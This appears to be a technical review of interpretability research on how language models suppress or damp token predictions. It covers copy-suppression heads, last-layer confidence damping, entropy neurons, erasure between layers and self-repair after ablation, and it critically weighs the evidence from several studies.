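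According to the naive-copying theory, early heads learn that a word seen once is likely to come up again, and they copy too freely, which leads to mistakes like "love and love". Negative heads then form to correct these mistakes.

The remaining theory is that negative heads might cancel a bias toward repeating the current token in models with tied embeddings, which use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens. In these models, the current token's embedding raises that token's score as the next token. McDougall and colleagues note that this theory can't explain negative heads in models with separate matrices. Still, the strongest negative heads they found were in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2, all of which have tied embeddings.

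Head 10.7 doesn't suppress function words, but this doesn't help to choose between the theories. Function words have short unembedding vectors, so the model is less likely to be overconfident about them or to repeat them through tied embeddings. There is also little reason to copy them.

Evidence from toy models counts against one version of the naive-copying theory. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models, trained to sort lists, in which one head copies tokens and another suppresses them. In GPT-2, the suppressing heads come after the copying heads and take the copied token as part of their input. In the list-sorting models, the two heads run in parallel, so the suppressing head doesn't receive the copying head's output and can't be responding to its errors. The paper concludes that suppression slightly adjusts the copying head, which fits the calibration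 account better, though sorting lists is very different from predicting text.

### Copying comes first in training

McDougall and colleagues proposed studying partly trained models to see whether negative heads appear along with copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) ran a closely related study, *Copying Before Suppression*, on Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They measured how often the checkpoints ranked the correct name above the repeated one in Mary and John sentences.

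Accuracy started near 50 per cent, fell well below it, then rose to almost 100 per cent. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy was lowest at step 2,000 of 143,000. The model's loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip also appeared in nine other training runs of models this size, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights.

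Dahiya and Blondin traced the wrong preference to heads that copy the repeated name. They selected these heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, replacing the heads' outputs with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. This shifted preference toward the correct name in every model. To check that the heads were copying, they changed only the name that the heads read at John's first mention. In the 160M model, the logit of the original name fell by 2.03 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.26.

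They then looked for a suppressor in the fully trained models. In each model, they chose the head whose replacement most reduced the correct name's lead and traced it back through the checkpoints.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the low point | 0.317 | 0.293 | 0.363 |
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Change after replacing the copying heads | +0.804 | +0.285 | +0.381 |
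| Suppressor's attention to the second "John", at the low point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| The same, at the end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Change after replacing the suppressor, at the end of training | −2.66 | −1.76 | −1.59 |
| Logit difference at the low point with the trained suppressor added | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |

At the low point, the head that later became a suppressor did almost nothing. For the last row, Dahiya and Blondin copied only that head's fully trained weights into the early model. This closed between 35 and 68 per cent of the gap between the early and final logit differences. Copying in eight randomly chosen heads closed no more than 11 per cent. Multiplying the immature head's own output by 16 left accuracy below one half in the 160M and 410M models, so the head still had to learn its function, not just produce a stronger output.

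In a 160M model trained for the study with more frequent checkpoints, a set of copying heads first caused clear harm at step 1,800. A set of suppressing heads first gave a clear benefit at step 6,000.

The order fits the naive-copying theory, in which suppression is useful only once there is copying to correct, but it doesn't prove that copying causes suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin say that the training data alone might impose the order, and that to settle the matter, researchers would have to alter how copying develops during training and watch the effect on suppression. Their smaller experiments suggest that the data do matter. They trained tiny models on a common rule, "copy the last symbol", with a rarer exception, and in all ten runs accuracy on the exceptions was below chance for a period. When they mixed Mary and John sentences into ordinary text, accuracy dipped below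 one half if these sentences made up 5 or 15 per cent of the training sequences, but not if they made up 30 per cent.

These results give little support to the overconfidence theory in its original form. At the 160M model's low point, the repeated name had an average probability of only 0.024, far from the range in which returns diminish. The model's top guess was neither name on nearly 99 per cent of prompts. But the repeated name is never right in these prompts, so by the δ (r − q) rule, lowering even this small probability would reduce the loss. The head was also not trained on these test sentences, and the model may have been overconfident about repetition in its training text.

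Tied embeddings may strengthen negative heads, but they aren't necessary, since Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices and still develops suppressors. The same order appeared in two of the Stanford GPT-2 models, which do have tied embeddings. Replacing the future suppressor changed the logit difference by about −0.002 in both runs at step 1,500, and by −1.93 and −1.51 at the end of training.

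The Pythia heads lower the wrong answer, "John", whereas head 10.7 lowers the right one, "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin's selection method guarantees this difference, because it picks the head whose removal most hurts the prediction of the correct name, and removing 10.7 would help it. Their study therefore shows when a helpful suppressor develops, and is only indirect evidence about heads like 10.7. It is also unclear whether the Pythia heads react to a predicted token, as copy suppression requires. Their attention depends partly on what the first MLP computes from the repetition, but Dahiya and Blondin could not identify the steps between that computation and the heads' attention.

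### How far the finding transfers

McDougall and colleagues ran their attention test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, the next size up. The two heads that stood out were among the three most negative on the Mary and John task. They also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia, and they say they don't understand the mechanism in these other models.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters during training and found that copy suppression heads emerge at similar points at each size. Dahiya and Blondin studied models with up to 12 billion parameters, but in their larger models they tested only how the effect of the repeated name changes during training and did not look for a suppressing head. All of these models are small by 2026 standards.

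Later work suggests that copy suppression matters for factual questions too. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al.) examines prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. Some heads favour the learned fact, and the results point to general copy suppression rather than detection of the false statement. If the prompt places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, such a head would suppress "Rome" because the word is in the prompt, and it would also suppress "Paris" if the prompt had said Paris. Consistent with this, strengthening the heads could also inhibit correct facts. The effect varied with the subject matter, and the heads in larger models were more specialised by category.

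Dahiya and Blondin report something similar on prompts that state the capitals of two countries and then ask for the first capital again. Accuracy fell from 0.567 to 0.083 early in training before recovering to 0.917. A head that lowers the competing capital's score had almost no effect during the dip, but at the end of training, replacing it cut the correct capital's lead from 1.97 to 0.64.

Attention heads in other models may not divide cleanly into copying heads and negative heads. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several correct answers, where a model has to name a new one each time. It scored each head's output for the subject and for the three answers, relative to the other heads in the same layer. Averaged across its models and datasets, most heads promoted some of these tokens and suppressed others, both at moderate rates. A search for a few dedicated suppressors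 like head 10.7 could miss much of the suppression in such models.

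## The last layer's push against confident facts

Head 10.7 suppresses tokens that already occur in the prompt. The prompt "As we all know, the capital of France is" doesn't contain "Paris", yet the probability of "Paris" drops sharply at the end of the network. Lv and colleagues report this drop in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, OPT-1.3B, and Llama-2 7B and its chat version. They call it a universal mechanism against overconfidence.

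Their main experiment put 15 countries into 15 templates like this one, giving 225 prompts. To find influential heads, they patched each head's output and measured the change in the capital's centred logit. For the last layer, they instead report probabilities, read with the logit lens. In GPT-2 Small, the capital's average probability was 32.9 per cent before the layer's heads, 13.4 per cent after them and 5.5 per cent after the MLP.

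They also placed one or two completed examples before the question and tried a different word order ("France's capital is"). The table gives the capital's average probability in GPT-2 Small. The log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), compare that probability with the combined probability of all other tokens. They are approximate because they are calculated here from the averages.

| Prompts | Before the last layer | After it | Fall in log odds | After it, with both interventions described below |
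|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no examples | 32.9% | 5.5% | 2.1 | 25.9% |
| One example | 74.8% | 31.4% | 1.9 | 63.5% |
| Two examples | 77.6% | 44.3% | 1.5 | 70.8% |
| "France's capital is", no examples | 8.6% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 5.3% |

Lv and colleagues describe the decline as relatively slight when the prompt contains examples, but it is smaller only in proportion and is larger in percentage points. In log odds, the fall is between 1.5 and 2.1 in every row, even where the capital's probability started below 9 per cent. A mechanism that responded to overconfidence should push hardest against the most confident answers, whereas these figures look more like a push of roughly constant size.

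### Frequent tokens and an average vector

Most heads in GPT-2 Small's last layer attend mainly to the first token of the prompt. Lv and colleagues calculated what these heads write when they attend there. Some favour common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, while others favour letters and word fragments unrelated to the task.

To test whether this lowers the capital's probability, they masked the attention so that each head could read only the last position. The capital's probability after the heads was then 31.7 per cent instead of 13.4, close to its value before the heads. The heads' normal output therefore causes most of the fall at this step. But the mask blocks every earlier token, not just the first, so the test doesn't show that the common tokens are responsible. Blocking heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the capital's probability only slightly. It mainly raised the probability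 of the country's name, which does occur in the prompt.

For the MLP, they fitted a linear approximation:

MLP output ≈ b + w_r · r + Σ_h w_h · a_h

Here r is the residual vector entering the layer, a_h is the output of head h, and each weight w is a single number. The vector b is the part of the output that is the same for every prompt. With the attention mask in place, subtracting b raised the capital's final probability from 15.5 to 25.9 per cent.

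Lv and colleagues suggest that b moves the stream towards an "average" token, which they define as the mean of the unembedding vectors, weighted by how often each token occurs in OpenWebText. In GPT-2 Small, b had a cosine similarity of 0.933 with this average, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction.

In the larger GPT-2 models, Lv and colleagues projected b onto the plane containing the average vector and the capital's vector. The projection pointed from the capital's vector towards the average, with a similarity of 0.976 in Medium and 0.661 in Large. The figure for Large is weak evidence, because a random direction in a plane would score at least 0.661 about 27 per cent of the time. Lv and colleagues call the hypothesis anecdotal. They could test it only in the GPT-2 family because they lacked training data for the other models.

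The heads don't work this way in every model either. In both versions of Llama-2, the last layer's heads raise the capital's probability, and only one of the 32 attends mostly to the first token. The last layer's MLP still lowers the capital's probability, so this effect is the only part of the mechanism that all the tested models share.

### Suppression, amplification or flattening?

The most useful evidence is that the last layer lowers the probability of the country's name, the main wrong answer, proportionally more than that of the capital, the right answer. In GPT-2 Small, the country's average probability drops from 28.6 per cent to 8.5 per cent after the heads and 2.0 per cent after the MLP. The capital is about 1.1 times as probable as the country before the layer and 2.8 times as probable after it. The layer moves probability from both names to other tokens, whose combined probability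 rises from about 38 per cent to 92 per cent.

Flattening alone can't do this. Its simplest form is temperature scaling, which *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as dividing every logit by a single number. That would have narrowed the capital's lead over the country.

The vector b is the same whether the prompt asks about France or Japan, so it can't be suppressing the correct answer specifically. It could be lowering the logits of all capitals or raising those of common tokens. In GPT-2 Small, b points strongly towards the average token but has little similarity to the direction from the capital to the average. Amplification of common tokens therefore seems a more likely explanation for this part of the effect than suppression of capitals. Confirming this would require measuring the centred logits of the correct capital, other capitals and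 common tokens before and after the last MLP.

We also don't know that the model was overconfident before the last layer. In ordinary text, "The capital of France is" can continue with "a", "the" or "not", and Lv and colleagues observe that the model tends to produce "not" after such prompts. "Paris" correctly answers the implied question, but it may well follow these words only occasionally. Without knowing how often it does, we can't say whether 32.9 per cent was too high or 5.5 per cent too low.

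### Why lower confidence can reduce the loss

If the model really is overconfident, damping reduces the average loss, as it does with head 10.7. Suppose the leading token is right 90 per cent of the time in some kind of context, and all the remaining probability is on a single alternative. The expected loss at 99 per cent and at 90 per cent confidence is

−0.9 ln 0.99 − 0.1 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.470

−0.9 ln 0.90 − 0.1 ln 0.10 ≈ 0.325

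The lower confidence raises the loss by about 0.095 when the token is right and reduces it by about 2.30 when the token is wrong. It therefore reduces the average loss if the token is right less than about 96 per cent of the time. Splitting the remaining probability equally among several alternatives adds the same amount to the loss at both confidence levels when the token is wrong, so the reduction is unchanged.

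To reduce the leading token's probability from 99 to 90 per cent, the network could lower that token's logit by 2.4, raise the alternative's by 2.4, or divide both logits by about 2.1. The argument therefore explains why training might produce damping, but not which of these forms it would take.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a more general theory of why training on this loss should produce calibrated base models, which are models that haven't been further trained to follow instructions. In the paper's experiments, base models were calibrated on question answering, and instruction tuning systematically broke that calibration.

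Lv and colleagues found that Llama-2 7B gave the capital a final probability of 29.1 per cent, while the chat version gave it 76.6 per cent. They suggest that tuning on human preferences may have weakened the damping, since people asking for a capital want its name. But the chat model may instead assign a higher probability to a direct answer from the start, so the final probabilities don't show that its last MLP behaves differently.

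### Neurons that flatten the distribution

Some neurons in the last MLP, called "entropy neurons", flatten the output distribution. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. Katz and Belinkov had already noticed neurons in GPT-2 that have large output weights but barely affect the logits directly. Gurnee and colleagues later found them independently, named them, and showed that increasing their activation changes the entropy of the output more than increasing the activation of other neurons does.

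In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in it to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions, so they flatten the output distribution by lengthening the residual vector, which makes the final LayerNorm shrink the logits. Direct logit attribution (DLA) doesn't measure this effect because it holds the LayerNorm scale fixed.

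Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting single neurons to their average activation on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in loss twice, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, fixing the scale removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. Rescaling accounted for around 80 per cent of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, but only around 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma.

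As in the cross-entropy calculation, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. The neuron is especially active on repeated text, where induction heads make the model very sure of the next token. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model sequences of 100 tokens, each then repeated exactly. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first half, the entropy of the predictions in the repeat fell by up to 70 per cent.

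They also identified token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M lowers confidence and brings the output closer to the overall frequencies of tokens by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Lv and colleagues' account suggests that lower confidence should instead go with a push towards common tokens.

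Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. The neuron shows that a fall in confidence doesn't by itself mean common tokens have become more likely, though a single neuron in Pythia doesn't contradict a finding about GPT-2's whole MLP.

### Confidence across the last few layers

The adjustment may also begin before the final layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. At each layer, they grouped the predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

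In the 32-layer Phi-2, accuracy levelled off around layer 26. The calibration gap kept growing until about layer 28, then shrank over the remaining layers to less than 0.09 in all four subject groups. Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern. Accuracy hardly changed during this "confidence correction phase", so the late layers made the models less overconfident without making many right answers wrong. The pattern was harder to isolate on reasoning questions, where accuracy rises gradually through the layers.

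Joshi and colleagues then removed the weakest 5 to 15 per cent of the unembedding matrix's directions, where entropy neurons write. Average calibration changed little, and they conclude that these directions play only a small part in it. However, entropy neurons act by changing the scale of the final normalisation, which comes before the unembedding. Altering the unembedding matrix doesn't change that scale, so one would expect the same result even if entropy neurons were responsible for much of the calibration.

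In Phi-2, they also averaged the directions in which the stream moved over the last three layers. Adding a small amount of this average to the stream improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on other sets of questions. The vector did not work in Mistral or Llama-2. Because calibration error only compares confidence with accuracy, it can't show whether the late layers lowered the chosen answer, raised the others or flattened them all.

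*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* casts some doubt on the idea that late layers treat confident answers differently. It used the tuned lens to follow the probability of the model's final prediction through the layers of five models on 12 datasets. The probability followed largely the same course whether the prediction was certain or uncertain. That would fit a late push of the same size in both cases, although a tuned lens can hide a shift that late layers make consistently.

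### What GPT-2's last layer does for ordinary text

Balogh provides further evidence that GPT-2 Small's last MLP lowers the probability of correct factual answers. For each of 20 factual prompts, he used an attribution method to pick the 20 neurons in this MLP with the most influence on the answer. Setting those neurons to zero raised the answer's probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points. The probability rose on 17 of the 20 prompts and fell appreciably on only one. Earlier research had treated such neurons as stores of facts, in which case setting them to zero should have lowered the probability.

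Many of the same neurons came up regardless of the fact, and Balogh reports that they push towards function words. For example, given the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the residual stream already favours "moon" before the MLP. One group of five neurons shifts the prediction towards "the", and the rest of the MLP brings it back to "moon".

Balogh describes these five neurons as resetting the vocabulary, and another ten as suppressing wrong candidates. But four of these fifteen (2123 and 2910 in the group of five, 584 and 2378 in the group of ten) are among Stolfo and colleagues' six entropy neurons. The tokens these four favour or oppose reflect only their small direct effect. Much of what looks like a reset or suppression may therefore be a flattening of the output distribution.

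Removing the group of five had effects that fit this explanation. A flatter distribution should help when the next word is hard to guess and do slight harm when it is easy. On Wikipedia text, the removal raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by 2.4 per cent in the less predictable contexts and lowered it by 0.4 per cent in the more predictable ones. Overall, perplexity rose by only 0.2 per cent.

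Balogh also removed 20 neurons together, including both of these groups, and perplexity rose from 31.79 to 32.44. This set overlaps with the neurons whose removal made facts more likely. He attributes the contrast to a trade-off between improving the prediction of common function words and making rarer factual answers less likely. A test that used only factual prompts would detect the harm to factual answers but not the improvement on function words.

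Together, the last layer's heads and MLP also improve the model's top guesses. At 204,800 positions in the Wikipedia text, the logit lens ranked the actual next token first 34.4 per cent of the time before the layer and 39.0 per cent after it. With the tuned lens, the figure before the layer was 37.3 per cent, so most of the apparent 4.6-point gain probably comes from the logit lens decoding the earlier layer inaccurately.

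The remaining gain of 1.7 points is a net figure. At 3.0 per cent of positions, the tuned lens ranked the right token first at this layer but at no earlier layer. The layer must therefore also have moved the right token out of first place in at least about 1.3 per cent of positions, or roughly 2,700 times.

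## Cancellation between layers and repair after removal

A component can get a negative score for a token that the model isn't proposing as an answer. This happens during erasure, when a later component cancels a vector that an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues speculated that transformers need erasure because they have far more neurons and head outputs than the residual stream has dimensions. Removing information that later layers no longer use would free space in the residual stream.

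Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, describe a clear case in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers of eight heads and a 512-dimensional stream. To follow a component's output b through the network, they used the projection ratio

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

where a is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that b is still fully present, and 0 means that nothing is left along its direction.

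In a test on 300 samples of training text, the output of head 0.2, in the first layer, stayed almost fully present through the second layer. After the attention heads of the third layer, the median fraction remaining was only 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer, 2.2 to 2.7, write in the opposite direction to head 0.2 and together remove about 91 per cent of its output.

Components can write opposite vectors without one responding to the other. To test for a causal link, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output only from the input that determines what the third layer's heads carry over. The ratio after those heads then stayed at 0.91, so the six heads read head 0.2's output and write something close to its negative.

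### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Given the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", GELU-4L predicts "bottom", with a lead of 1.07 over "top". DLA attributes a substantial part of that lead to head 0.2. But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its score for "bottom" over "top" stayed the same. Head 0.2 writes a vector that happens to line up with "bottom", whatever the text is about. Replacing the input in the same way sharply changed the scores of other heads that DLA ranked highly.

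This test shows only that the push towards "bottom" is constant, and a constant push could still help "bottom" to win. The erasure is evidence that it doesn't. On 30 other texts, Janiak and colleagues compared head 0.2's effect on the gap between the model's top two predictions with the effect on that gap of what the six heads write in response. The two effects had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the six heads cancelled about 61 per cent of head 0.2's apparent contribution. That is less than the 91 per cent above, presumably because the heads don't write an exact negative copy, so the share they cancel depends on the tokens compared.

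In a small example of what happens to the eraser's score, the unembedding vector is (1, 2) for "bottom" and (0, 1) for "top", and the normalisation scale is fixed at 1.

| Component | Output | Amount for "bottom" | Amount for "top" | Lead of "bottom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early writer | (2, 0) | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Eraser | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Answering head | (0, 1) | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

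The eraser lowers "bottom" by 2, so it looks like a strong suppressor of the correct answer. But the early writer may only have been recording something else, such as the token's position in the text, in a direction that overlaps with the vector for "bottom". Only the answering head uses the prompt to choose between the two words.

The logit lens would also be misleading here. It would show "bottom" leading by 2 after the writer and no lead after the eraser, as though the model had computed the answer and then suppressed it. Ablating the eraser alone would raise the final lead from 1 to 3, which would seem to confirm the suppression. But ablating both the writer and the eraser would leave the lead at 1.

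Copy suppression also cancels something that earlier components wrote, and it weakens when they are removed. But the name movers in GPT-2 write "Mary" because the prompt makes Mary the likely next word, whereas head 0.2 writes towards "bottom" on any text. Matched prompts with different correct answers can therefore distinguish the two cases. If "top" became the right answer, the eraser in the table would still score −2 for "bottom", while a copy suppressor would suppress "top" instead. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over such prompts, since a constant push helps on some of them and hurts on others. Their evidence comes from one head in one very small model.

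### The Hydra effect

When a researcher removes the name movers, head 10.7 partly compensates by suppressing "Mary" less. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, report similar self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model. They chose 1,209 factual prompts that the model can complete correctly, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured the change in each later layer's direct contribution to the leading token's centred logit.

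In their detailed examples, one later attention layer contributed much more after the removal, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLPs lower the leading token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the removal. For layers in the middle of the network, the attention and MLP changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. For example, if one of these layers adds 2 to the answer's logit, removing it lowers that logit by only about 0.6.

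The deeper the ablated layer, the more of the repair comes from MLPs. At layer 23, they account for almost all of it, and a linear fit on the removed contribution explains 92 per cent of the variance in their response across prompts.

This is good evidence that late MLPs in Chinchilla lower the logits of correct answers. However, the correct answer was also the leading token, so the experiment can't show whether the MLPs would treat a leading wrong answer differently. It also leaves out the other tokens, so it can't rule out flattening. An MLP that wrote a small negative copy of the whole residual stream would flatten the logits by shrinking every centred logit in proportion. McGrath and colleagues ask whether looking at more tokens would show that the erasing components have a recalibrating effect.

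### Repair by the normalisation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while several models read ordinary text. They define the amount of repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's centred logit when the head's output is replaced with its output on unrelated text, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the repair is 0.3.

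They expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all of the repair, but the final normalisation turned out to do a good part of it. Let S and S′ be the normalisation scale before and after the ablation. If no later component responds, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

A useful head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing the head usually shortens the stream and scales up the remaining contributions to the logits. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing a head that contributes 0.5 changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2 per cent change of scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

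In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for head 11.2 on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99 per cent when they replaced it with averages, and 100 per cent when they replaced it with zeros. Across many layers and models, the change in scale made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They consider this figure rough because the amount of repair varies enormously from token to token and sometimes exceeds the head's contribution.

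For a suppressor, the error can have either sign. Suppose a head lowers the same token's logit by 0.5, so removing it should raise the logit by 0.5. If removing the head shortens the stream and S/S′ is again 1.02, the logit rises by 0.81. But a suppressor may well point against the rest of the stream, and removing it then lengthens the stream. With a ratio of 0.98, the logit rises by only 0.19.

### Repair by releasing suppression

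Other repair does come from later components. Suppose an early head adds x to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7x. The head's direct effect is x, but removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

They traced much of the repair to small sets of neurons in the last MLP. On more than 40 per cent of the tokens where head 30.8 in Llama-7B contributed most, the strongest repairing neuron, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect. The neurons involved change with the text. With head 10.11 removed from Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16 per cent of the tokens with the most repair.

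On such tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair typically lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards, even though the last MLP as a whole nearly always raised that logit.

Copy suppression accounts for 39 per cent of self-repair in the name task, through the same kind of release. McDougall and colleagues measured this share by ablating the three name movers and adding up the changes in every later head's contribution to the logit difference. Backup heads, by contrast, contribute little in the intact model because they attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. Once the name movers are gone, the backup heads attend to the name and copy it themselves.

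Later studies also find that the repairing components are often already active before anything is removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the prompt from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Copy suppression weakens with each removal and almost disappears by the tenth. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair can reflect constant opposition between components in the intact model. In the name task, all seven heads that fit its formula for this opposition act as counterweights.

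### Ablation as a test of suppression

Removing a component can change nothing for at least two reasons. McGrath and colleagues illustrate them with a component whose output is x and a later one whose output is f, where the result is x + f. Under erasure, f is always −x, so x never reaches the output and the result is zero with or without the first component. Under backup, f is zero while x is intact, so x supplies the whole result. When the first component is removed, f takes on x's usual value and the result stays the same.

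Removing a suppressor can also trigger repair. Head 10.7 lowers a token's logit, which leaves head 11.10 less to suppress. When 10.7 is ablated, 11.10 suppresses more, so ablating 10.7 alone understates its direct effect. McDougall and colleagues attribute up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss to its effect on 11.10.

Ablating one head at a time is also a poor way to find the components that repair the damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model placed a backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised this to 94 per cent.

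The safest course is to remove a suspected suppressor and the components it responds to, first separately and then together. Rushing and Nanda also suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation scale fixed, or patching only particular paths through the network. A fixed scale would hide flattening, so it makes sense to run the ablation once with the scale fixed and once with it free.

### When one layer opposes the next

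Erasure may be much more common than the GELU-4L example suggests. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors that whole layers, attention and MLP together, add to the stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven open model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of adjacent layers had a mean cosine similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

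A similarity of −0.2 is far from what chance would produce, because the similarity between random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B has a standard deviation of about 0.016. But the effect is much weaker than the erasure in GELU-4L. If the two layers' outputs are equally long, −0.2 means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first one wrote, and that this removal accounts for only 4 per cent of the second output's squared length.

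The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5 per cent of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear by 21 per cent. Most of it comes from MLPs, which oppose both the previous MLP and the attention heads before them.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the previous one by scaling the earlier layer's output by factors between 0 and 2 in the stream that the next layer reads. The next layer opposed the earlier output more strongly as that output grew, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the earlier output, the similarity between the two layers' outputs turned positive, especially in early layers, so the next layer was supplying some of what was missing, much as in self-repair.

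They also asked which parts of the earlier output the next layer opposes. To find out, they used the layer's Jacobian J, the matrix that approximates the layer's response to a small input change Δ as JΔ. The symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, has perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ. If the input changes by 1 along one of these eigenvectors, the stream after the layer changes by about 1 + λ along it. The layer therefore cancels the change completely when λ is −1, leaves it alone when λ is 0, and increases it by half when λ is +0.5.

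Patrawala and colleagues examined 50 cases where the next layer opposed the previous one, using the 50 directions that held the most of the earlier layer's output. The eigenvalues for these directions clustered near −1 and +0.5, whereas in 50 cases without opposition they clustered near 0. The next layer evidently doesn't shrink all of the earlier output by the same proportion. But these directions account for only a little over 15 per cent of that output's variance, and the remaining directions may not show the same clusters.

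### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which can gather more context through its attention heads, removes the unsuitable ones. For example, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two.

Some of their observations fit this idea. Opposition is more common on numbers, dates and punctuation marks, whose meaning depends on the surrounding text. It also increases by about one opposing pair of layers per token for every additional 1,000 tokens of context. However, they state that they did not test the hypothesis. Testing it would require identifying the proposed features and checking that the next layer removes the wrong ones.

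An eigenvalue of −1 doesn't establish rejection either, because the symmetric part of the Jacobian shows only the layer's response along the original direction. A layer could remove a vector from one direction and write the same information in another, where later layers could still use it.

*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. If the next layer specifically targeted what the previous layer had just written, its MLP should damp that vector more than one the previous layer wrote at a different token. The paper reports that it damps that vector less. In models with gated MLPs, it traces the damping to neurons whose gates are closed. Each neuron in such an MLP multiplies two readings of the residual stream, one of which first passes through a function that acts as the gate. For negative inputs, the usual functions return a slightly negative number instead of zero, so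 a closed gate lets a little of the other reading through with its sign reversed.

Averaged over directions, the next gated MLP cancels 15 to 46 per cent of a vector's size, though it amplifies between a fifth and a third of individual directions. Much of the cancellation between layers may therefore be a general shrinking of the residual stream rather than selective removal of unsuitable features.

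### Opposed vectors and lowered answers

Cancellation between layers doesn't have to lower the answer's logit. Suppose that one layer writes (2, −1) and the next writes (−1, 2), with the same unembedding vectors as in the cupboard example. The two outputs have a cosine similarity of −0.8, yet each layer raises the lead of "bottom" over "top" by 1. The lead depends only on what the layers write along the difference between the two unembedding vectors, which here is (1, 1). Patrawala and colleagues compared whole output vectors, so their results don't show whether any answer token's logit fell relative to another token's.

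The effect is also strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, whereas the claims about suppressed answers concern the last few. It is absent in Microsoft's Phi models and in GPT-2, where negative heads are best documented. So adjacent-layer opposition can't explain GPT-2's head 10.7, and that head isn't evidence for propose-and-reject.

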